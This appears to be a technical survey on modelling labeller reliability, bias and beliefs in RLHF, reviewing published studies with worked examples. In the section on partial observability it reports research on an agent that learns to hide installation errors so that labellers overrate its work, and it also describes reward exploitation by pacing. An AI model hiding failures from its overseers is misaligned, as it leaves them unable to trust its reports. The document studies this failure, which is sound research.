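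The cheapest consistency check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeats 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, a project that buys 10,000 labels for $5,000 would pay another $250 for 500 repeats. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful labellers. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A thorough check would include repeats after a week or two, reworded items and interviews, and would add at least 50% to the cost.

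### Why labellers disagree in practice

Zhang and colleagues studied why labellers disagree, which consistency tests do not show. They read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which labellers had disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten types. A disagreement can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one fair reading | 20% | 22% |
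| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

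For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one model described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt.

Three of the researchers checked the scheme by independently labelling 50 new examples from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2), so the percentages are approximate. They inferred the causes from the texts without asking the labellers.

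Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence makes carelessness a poor general explanation, but it does not show that the preferences are stable. Someone who picked the long answer about necklaces may always like detail, or may have noticed the extra detail that day and formed a preference because of it. Only asking the same person to compare the answers again could distinguish these two cases.

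AI judges do not flag the pairs that divide people either. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

Coyne's roles suggest different responses to these causes. For errors, a developer needs labellers who know the subject. A representative group may need to decide whether to comply with a contested request. Length and format are mostly matters of style, which Coyne would largely leave to the designers. A developer willing to set a house style could add a sentence about length to the labelling instructions to address the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

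## Modelling how reliable each labeller is

Suppose repeats and consistency checks suggest that labellers want roughly the same thing but differ in care or knowledge. A developer can then keep one shared reward and let only the noise vary from person to person. The usual way is to give each labeller $j$ their own rationality coefficient $\beta_j$ (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that sets the price of drifting during training):

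$$P_j(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]\big)$$

The chance of picking the better response is then:

| Coefficient | Reward gap of 0.2 | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A labeller with a coefficient of 0 picks either response with equal probability, and one with a coefficient of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A negative coefficient describes someone who tends to pick the worse response.

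If labellers share a reward, a pooled fit still ranks responses correctly as long as everyone judges the same mix of pairs and nobody has a negative coefficient. Its only disadvantage is that it needs more data than a fit that is given each labeller's coefficient. If half the labellers have a coefficient of 2 and half have 0.2, it needs about 67% more labels on close pairs.

The estimated rewards can rank responses in the wrong order when different people judge different pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Careful labellers with a coefficient of 2 compare A with C, and A wins 88% of the time. Careless labellers with a coefficient of 0.2 compare B with C, and B wins 60% of the time. The pooled fit gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.4, although B is the better response. This could easily happen, for instance, if a developer sends medical questions to doctors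 and everything else to crowdworkers.

### Estimating reliability and reward together

Developers rarely know the coefficients in advance, so they estimate them along with the reward. This idea is older than RLHF. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) names Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, as the most similar earlier work. In Crowd-BT, the developer holds the coefficients fixed and improves the reward, then holds the reward fixed and improves the coefficients, and repeats. With a linear reward, each step is an ordinary logistic regression, but the combined problem can have several local solutions, so the result can depend on the starting point.

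Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, use a simpler version in which each person has a fixed probability of flipping the true order. Suppose one labeller flips 10% of the time and two others flip 40% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B started out equally likely to be better, the odds for A are

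$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=4$$

so one careful person outweighs two careless ones, and A is better with 80% probability. The algorithm then re-estimates each person's flipping rate from how often they disagree with these probabilities, refits the ranking, and starts again. (Their version also uses the features of the two items, which supply the starting odds.)

In both versions, people who agree with the emerging ranking gain influence over it. This is sensible if the ranking is close to the truth, but it can reinforce errors if the ranking is wrong.

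### Reliability or strength of feeling

Suppose one labeller picks A over B 60% of the time and another picks it 90% of the time. The log odds are 0.41 and 2.20. In the formula, each is a reliability coefficient multiplied by a reward gap. The second labeller may be about 5.4 times as reliable as the first, or may be equally reliable but care about 5.4 times as much about the difference between A and B, or the explanation may be a mix of the two. Asking them again measures the two percentages more precisely but does not separate reliability from the reward gap, because the choices depend only on the product.

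The models in this section assume that both labellers have the same reward gap, so the whole difference between them must come from reliability. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under this assumption, if everyone judges the same pair, the log odds on that pair give each person's coefficient up to a common factor. The factor stays unknown because doubling every coefficient and halving every reward changes no prediction, so the developer can safely set it by giving one labeller a coefficient of 1. In a simulation with true coefficients of 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25, which is small enough to spot someone who clicks at random but probably too large to rank two decent labellers.

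Extra data could replace part of the assumption. For example, researchers could mix in questions with checkable answers and measure each labeller's accuracy on them. This only helps if labellers who notice a wrong sum are equally careful when judging tone.

Response times can also separate caution from strength of feeling. In the drift-diffusion model, a labeller with a higher coefficient waits for more evidence, while one with a larger reward gap gathers it faster. If the second labeller gets to 90% by being more cautious, they should take about 22 times as long as the first, but if they get there by caring more, they should take about 26% less time. Response times can't separate skill from strength of feeling, because a labeller who sees the difference more clearly also answers faster.

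### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows the coefficients can use them to decide who should judge the next pair. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each labeller, its algorithm calculates how far the distribution would be from the true reward after that labeller's answer, averaged over the rewards that are still plausible and both possible answers. It then asks the labeller with the lowest expected error.

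Surprisingly, this is often not the most reliable one. A labeller who never makes a mistake and always picks A shows that A is better but not by how much. A labeller who occasionally slips gives away the size of the gap through how often they slip. The standard measure of how much one answer reveals about a gap $d$ is the Fisher information,

$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(\beta d)$$

For a gap of 1, an answer carries the most information about the gap when the labeller's coefficient is about 2.4, which means they pick the better response 92% of the time. An answer from someone with a coefficient of 10 carries about a hundredth as much. But for a gap of 0.24, the labeller with a coefficient of 10 would be the best one to ask. Reliable labellers are most useful when the two responses have similar rewards, and when the developer doesn't yet know which response is better.

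Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 labellers, whose coefficients were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable labeller, always asking one with a coefficient of 1, or choosing a labeller at random. It began with reliable labellers and moved to noisier ones as the remaining uncertainty came to be about size. Every method was given all the coefficients, so the test shows a gain from choosing labellers well but doesn't measure the gain over pooled labels.

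Freedman and colleagues add a price for asking a labeller, so at each step their algorithm either acts on what it has learned or pays for another comparison. In the main experiment, it recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are most relevant. The professors have reliability coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50. The algorithm earned more when it could choose the professor than when it was given one at random, and in the random case it usually failed to find the best conference.

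The professors in this example differ in reliability to an extreme degree. With relevance scores of 8 for applied papers and 1 for theory papers, the middle professor prefers the applied paper only 52% of the time, so two of the three are nearly useless as labellers. The simpler methods in the comparison, which gathered data for a fixed period and then stopped, relied on that middle professor. People on real labelling teams probably differ much less, so choosing between them would help less.

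### Reliability that depends on the question

A lawyer may be an excellent judge of answers about contracts and a poor judge of answers about Python. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore let the coefficient depend on the two items under comparison as well as the labeller:

$$P_j(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_j(A,B)\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

In one experiment, simulated robots learned from comparisons made by four artificial labellers, each an expert on one range of situations. Picking a labeller at random for each comparison and treating all the labels alike gave an average final score of 396 on a balancing task and 259 on a walking task. Sending each comparison to the best expert raised these scores to 756 and 890. The walking result is much stronger evidence, because each condition had five runs and the standard deviation on the balancing task was more than 330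 points.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a gain over pooled labels, and the gain is large. But it comes from collecting better labels rather than from modelling the same labels better. The program also had access to the experts' true coefficients, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out nobody can directly observe in real people.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a coarser version that a developer could estimate. They sort prompts into topics and give labeller $j$ a coefficient $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each topic $k$. Their algorithm then chooses the comparison and labeller that together most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward. In a simulation with 20 labellers, five topics and 1,000 labels, most of the improvement came from choosing the comparisons. The average error in the estimated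 reward parameters was 3.30 when the algorithm chose neither, 2.16 when it chose only the labellers, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both.

They also prove that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative, and suggest that some non-lawyers should label law questions. In the model, this works because occasional mistakes reveal the size of the gap in reward between two answers. The argument fails if non-lawyers share a misconception, because their mistakes would then not be random.

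For a test on real data, the researchers turned PRISM's slider ratings into 42,306 comparisons and divided the participants into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons and used each model to pick the best of two to four responses per question. When the dual method selected the training data, the picked responses had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 with random selection. With a larger batch size, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Each PRISM participant rated only their own conversations, so this is a better test of choosing questions than of sending one question to different people.

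To fix the scale of the coefficients they were estimating, the researchers set every group's coefficient to 1 on one topic. Setting it for one group would have been enough, and setting it for all 14 also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. If they are not, the error can spread to the other estimates.

### Predicting reliability from who the labeller is

Most labellers judge too few pairs for a good individual estimate. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict the coefficient from a description $v$ of the labeller, such as their age, location and experience with chatbots:

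$$\beta(v)=\psi_0(v)+\gamma^\top\psi(v)$$

Here $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of the description, and the fit estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the reward. The term $\psi_0$ has no adjustable weight, so it separates reliability from reward by fixing their scale and sign. The sign has to be fixed because reversing every coefficient and every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether a crowd tends to pick the better response or the worse one.

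On the same 42,306 PRISM comparisons, the estimated coefficient was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.16 higher for people in the United States. It was only 0.009 higher for people fluent in English. The very narrow confidence intervals probably overstate the precision, because they were calculated as if all comparisons were independent, even though each participant supplied about 28 on average.

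These numbers may also not measure reliability. Older participants may be more careful, feel more strongly, or have tastes closer to the reward that best fits everyone. The paper describes a labeller with a coefficient of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial, which assumes the first explanation is correct.

The paper's practical test measures the effect of caution, not of modelling reliability. It used the same fitted reward to choose among 20 responses in two ways. Choosing by the lower end of each reward's confidence interval scored 254.7 on an independent reward model, compared with 253.0 for choosing by the estimate itself. Neither this study nor the dual active learning study compares its reward model with a pooled fit to the same human labels, so how much the coefficients improve a chatbot's reward model remains largely untested.

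### When a minority looks unreliable

Every model in this section assumes that all labellers share one reward. Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. state this assumption and leave differences in taste to other work. But the models can be fitted to any set of labels, and if tastes do differ, they will rate labellers who consistently hold a minority preference as unreliable.

Suppose ten labellers each judge two kinds of pair. In half of the pairs, one answer is factually better, and everyone prefers it. In the other half, one answer is short and the other long, and eight labellers prefer the short one while two prefer the long one. All the reward gaps are 2 and everyone is equally careful, so each labeller picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time.

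The shared reward reflects the preferences of the eight labellers. The other two agree with it on 88% of the factual pairs and 12% of the length pairs, or exactly half overall, so the best single coefficient for them is zero. The fit therefore gives no weight to any of their answers, including their good answers about facts.

Letting the coefficient vary by topic fixes the problem with the factual answers. On length, it gives the two people a coefficient of −1, so each of their votes for a long answer counts as evidence that the short one is better. Many of these models rule out negative coefficients, in which case the votes have no effect. Either way, the fitted gap on length is 2, the same as if nobody had wanted the long answer. A pooled fit would have given 0.99, because the short answer wins 73% of the comparisons, so in this example the simpler model preserves some of the disagreement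 that the more sophisticated one hides.

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that picks its own labellers could stop asking some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness limits on who gets asked. An audit would show that a group has low estimated reliability, but not whether its members are careless.

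Repeated comparisons can help with that. In the example, the two people who like long answers contradict themselves on 21% of repeats, as often as the other eight and much less than if they clicked at random. A developer can check whether labellers with low coefficients also contradict themselves often. If they don't, carelessness does not explain their low coefficients, and the developer needs to either model their systematic bias or fit a separate reward for them.

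## Modelling bias, mistaken beliefs and missing information

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but not an error that most labellers make in the same direction. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but labellers overrate B by 4 because it sounds more confident. They then choose A with probability $\sigma(1-4)$, or about 5%, and more labels only make the estimate of that probability more precise. The usual consistency checks also miss this error, because the labellers agree with each other and give the same answer when asked again.

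A developer who knows how labellers err can include that error in the labeller model. The model still assumes that labellers choose by a logistic function, but applies the function to what they perceive or believe instead of to the reward itself. The developer then infers the reward from their choices. Researchers have tried this for several kinds of error.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

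The standard formula predicts which clip of an agent's behaviour a person will prefer by adding up the rewards within each clip. This sum is called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. In one of its examples, the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, although most people would probably prefer the first.

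Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $c$ and the resulting choice rule are

$$\text{regret}(c)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],\qquad P(c_1\succ c_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(c_2)-\text{regret}(c_1)\big)$$

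If the agent starts five steps from the goal, $V^*$ is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a total reward of −2 and end where $V^*$ is −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away also give −2 but end where $V^*$ is −7, so the regret is 4. The formula predicts that people choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues compare an action's average outcome with that of the best action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. This changes what the labels can reveal. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0 or a gamble that pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. People who judge outcomes without error prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their labels don't show whether the agent should gamble.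 People who judge decisions prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it lost, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

To test the two rules on people, the researchers used a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery. They first taught participants the dollar reward for every event, such as $50 for reaching the destination. Fifty participants then gave 1,812 usable preferences between pairs of clips. The average prediction loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving people's actual choices a probability of 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. Regret predicted the choices better, but most of what people did remained unpredictable under either rule.

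The distinction hardly matters for comparisons between single chatbot responses. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper by the same group, shows that the usual way of fine-tuning language models follows from either rule. It matters more when people compare long sequences of actions, where a good decision can have a bad result.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

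The regret rule assumes that the agent will act perfectly once the clip ends. But a labeller who watches a car take a short road along a cliff may worry about how the car will handle the next bend. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the perfect agent with the one the labeller imagines:

$$P(c_1\succ c_2)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{c_1}A^{\pi}(s,a)-\sum_{c_2}A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]\Big)$$

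Here $\pi$ is the policy the labeller expects the agent to follow and $\alpha$ is a rationality coefficient. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better it is, on average, to take action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The full formula also discounts later steps. If the labeller expects the agent to act perfectly, the rule is the same as the regret rule.

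A wrong belief can produce a harmful label even when the labeller has the right values. Suppose a risky route leads to a junction where the correct turn earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10, while a safe route earns 0. If the labeller thinks the agent will turn correctly 90% of the time, the risky route seems worth 8 on average, so they recommend it. If the agent turns correctly only 40% of the time, the route is worth −2.

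Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs costing 200. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and simulated labellers judged it by what they believed that rate to be. The trained agent's average returns were:

| Rate the labeller assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
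| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Labellers who wrongly assumed a perfect agent never lost more than about 1.1 points compared with the correct belief, while those who underestimated a perfect agent lost 4.4 to 6.2. The regret rule's optimistic assumption was therefore a fairly safe default in this grid, but it could be much more dangerous where one failure is catastrophic.

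The researchers also asked people to compare 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

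The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, as their written comments confirmed, but it may also have made them care more about safety. Either change would produce the same clicks. A developer should correct for a changed belief if it is wrong, but there may be nothing to correct if the video changed how much people value caution.

### Seeing only part of what happened

Labellers can also misjudge behaviour because they didn't see all of it. A user who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't read the web pages the chatbot consulted. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeller who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about what really happened, $s$. The labeller then compares average rewards under that belief:

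$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)-\sum_s B(s\mid o')\,G(s)\Big]\Big)$$

where $G(s)$ is the total reward of $s$ and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In an illustration with invented rewards, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −6 because it causes trouble later, and no attempt 0. If the installation works half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 2 on average, and one that hides them earns 0.

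The log is empty both when the agent hides a failure and when it never tried. Suppose the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. They then value an empty log at −0.6, which is better than a visible error. Hiding errors now appears to earn 2.7 on average, so training favours it. The same happens whenever the labeller puts the chance of concealment below one third. The 10% estimate may have been accurate when labelling began, and become wrong only because training made concealment common. Lang and colleagues point out that a labeller who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average.

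They call this failure deceptive inflation: the agent makes people overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so gets a higher apparent reward. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to make people underestimate its work less. In their second example, a successful installation produces no message, and a labeller who is too quick to take silence as a sign of failure teaches the agent to print a long log that nobody wants. The paper proves that if what labellers observe is fully determined by what happened, and the truly best policy would not also look best to them, the policy that standard RLHF settles on must show at least one of these failures. The argument also applies to DPO.

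A developer who knows what labellers believe can use the formula above to infer the real rewards. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated labellers whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method missed the best action in all four test settings, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels in that setting did not fully determine the reward.

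Knowing what labellers believe is not always enough, because they cannot see some differences in what the agent did. A successful installation looks the same to them whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Their labels therefore determine only an average of the rewards for these two cases, weighted by the labeller's belief about how likely each one is. A fitted reward model could assign far too high a reward to success with suppressed errors and too low a reward to success without them, and still predict every choice. Training on that reward would encourage the agent to hide errors. The developer needs to show labellers more at least some of the time, for example by giving some of them the complete record, at a higher cost per label.

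### Weighing losses more than gains

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more. If an outcome lies a distance $d$ above or below that point, its perceived value is

$$v_{\text{gain}}(d)=d^{\,\alpha},\qquad v_{\text{loss}}(d)=-\lambda\,d^{\,\alpha}$$

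In their 1992 experiments, the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. If we ignore how people distort probabilities, a person with these parameters would need a possible gain of about $251 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

The same habit could bias comparisons of text. Suppose a bold answer is better than a bland one by 3 on insight and worse by 2 on tone, for a real advantage of 1. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally picks the bold answer 73% of the time. If the labeller takes the bland answer as the reference point and multiplies losses by 2.25 (leaving out the exponent), the advantage becomes $3-4.5=-1.5$, and they pick the bold answer only 18% of the time. If the extra weight on losses is a mistake, training on these labels would make the model blander than people want.

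Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use prospect theory to design a training method. It needs only a verdict of good or bad on each response, so no pairs are necessary. As in DPO, the reward is implicit in the policy, $r=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. In the notation of *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to improve factual accuracy, the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over all labelled responses, with

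$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

and $\lambda_y$ equal to $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match the label. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is also the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. The logistic function replaces the original curve because the exponent made training unstable. The developer sets $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, which control how much good and bad examples count.

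Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and matched it with up to 90% fewer good examples. This makes KTO useful where people leave a thumbs up or down but rarely compare answers. The result is weak evidence that labellers are loss-averse about text, because the researchers took the shape of the curve from experiments with money and did not measure loss aversion in their labellers. They also found that a simpler method with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model but the largest, so a well-shaped loss function may help for reasons unrelated to psychology. They conclude that no single loss function is best everywhere.

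Unlike the other models here, KTO trains the policy to maximise value as a loss-averse person would perceive it. A developer who regards loss aversion as a bias would instead estimate it and remove it from the inferred reward. KTO's approach is right if people really do suffer more from a rude sentence than they gain from an insightful one.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from bias

Deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake or a value is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward can be paired with some planner to give any behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the reward.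 Even a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation therefore cannot rule out any reward.

The problem also arises with perfectly ordinary explanations. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two answers more often the greater the difference in length. Each extra 100 words adds $w$ to the reward and $b$ to a bias in favour of text that looks thorough, so the choices depend only on $w+b$:

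| | Labellers value detail | Labellers mistake length for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per extra 100 words, $w$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bias per extra 100 words, $b$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of picking an answer 100 words longer | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of picking an answer 300 words longer | 95% | 95% |
| What the model should write | Longer answers | Shorter answers |

No number of comparisons between answers of different lengths can distinguish these explanations, and repeating the questions doesn't help either.

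Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. In the table, that would favour the first column, which needs no bias term, but choosing it amounts to assuming that people want whatever they click. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem is general. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The shortest programs include one for a person who wants exactly what they do, one for a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, and one for a person who wants the opposite and always fails. Each is only a few lines longer than a program that just reproduces the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

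The paper also conjectures that the true explanation is complicated, because it must specify how strong each bias is and in which situations it appears. As support, the paper cites people's disagreements over what counts as rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule out the idea of someone who always does the opposite of what they want by making an assumption about values and rationality, which the two call a normative assumption, and not by observation. Developers already make one when they require the rationality coefficient to be positive. Absurd explanations are therefore easy to exclude in practice, but both columns of the table are plausible, and a developer needs an acceptable reason to choose between them.

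Modest extra assumptions can be enough to separate a bias towards length from the real value of longer answers. A developer could pad some answers with 100 words of repetition and ask people to compare them with the originals. If the padded versions win 60% of the time, and the developer assumes that nobody values repetition, the bias is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 per 100 words. If the fitted reward for 100 extra words of ordinary text is 1, and the same bias applies there, their real value is about 0.59. Both assumptions could be wrong, but they are much easier to defend than the assumption that labellers have no bias at all.

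Knox and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching participants the rewards. Since they knew what participants were supposed to want, they could use the choices to learn how people choose. This was not possible in the driving study, because participants had their own views on speed and safety.

### How much a wrong labeller model costs

Every labeller model is wrong to some degree, so a developer needs to know which errors matter. Lang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Skalse and Abate as a general warning that a wrong choice rule can lead to wrong rewards. How wrong the rewards are varies greatly with the kind of error.

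A slightly wrong noise curve usually preserves the order of two responses but can badly distort the inferred reward gap between them. Under the logistic formula, moving a choice rate from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04. Moving it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.70, and from 99% to 99.9% by 2.3. A developer who ignores a small rate of misclicks will therefore estimate the gap well when choices are nearly even but badly when they are one-sided. This matters if the reward is used to trade off a large gain on one quality against smaller losses on others.

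*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits the partial-return formula. The developer then mistakes each action's advantage over the best available action for its reward. This advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that maximises the total therefore still acts optimally, so the confusion is harmless in this respect.

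The danger comes from a constant that the labels don't determine. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no predicted choice. In the earlier task, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. After the shift these become 2 and 0, so an agent can earn 2 points every two steps by pacing back and forth and never has a reason to finish.

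Something similar happened with real labels, where the harm from using the wrong formula, partial return, depended on which comparisons were collected. Knox and colleagues found that fitting partial return produced worse behaviour than random actions until they collected extra comparisons in which one clip ended the task early. With those included, both partial return and regret always led to near-optimal behaviour on training sets of about 180 or more labels. On sets of roughly 18 to 90, regret succeeded more often.

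Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in what the developer assumes labellers believe cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided the labels would otherwise determine the total rewards. But how small the error must be depends on how much the beliefs reveal about the rewards. In the software example, suppose the developer knows that skipping the installation is worth 0. Labellers then value an empty log at the probability of concealment times the reward of a hidden failure. If they think that probability is 30% and the developer assumes 35%, the inferred reward of a hidden failure is −5.1 instead of −6, and the agent still learns to leave errors visible. If they think it is 2% and the developer assumes 7%, the inferred reward is −1.7, and the same five-percentage-point error makes hiding a failure seem better than showing it.

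Dandekar and colleagues give a similar bound for beliefs about ability. If a labeller's estimate of an action's long-run value is wrong by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The proof assumes that labellers choose between single actions without error and that the policy is simple enough to follow every label exactly. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 100 times the error, so it is weak for long tasks.

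### Changing the labellers to fit the model

The work described so far adapts the formula to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead try to make people choose as the formula assumes. They used the delivery game again and taught every participant its rewards. They then tried three ways to get some participants to choose by partial return and others by regret.

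In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. A developer could not do this in practice, because calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback on their answers. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a different game about a spaceship. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

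The table gives the share of preferences that each rule predicts correctly when applied without noise, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence:

| What changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
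| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

It was easier to move people towards partial return than towards regret, partly because they were already closer to regret. Training for regret also did not carry over to the second game. Participants in that group found it harder to concentrate and to calculate regret, so the researchers suspect fatigue. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, changing the question had no significant effect on how well people followed the intended rule.

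The groups are small, and the significance tests treat preferences from the same person as independent. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training. The large effect of showing numbers is convincing, but a larger study is needed to confirm the smaller effects of wording.

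Labels that fit the formula better did not always produce a better reward. After training for partial return, people followed that rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good behaviour less often than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the undetermined constant. People who judge only what happens inside a clip give no information about where the agent is heading, which the control group had given without being asked. In most of the other comparisons, influencing people improved the learned reward.

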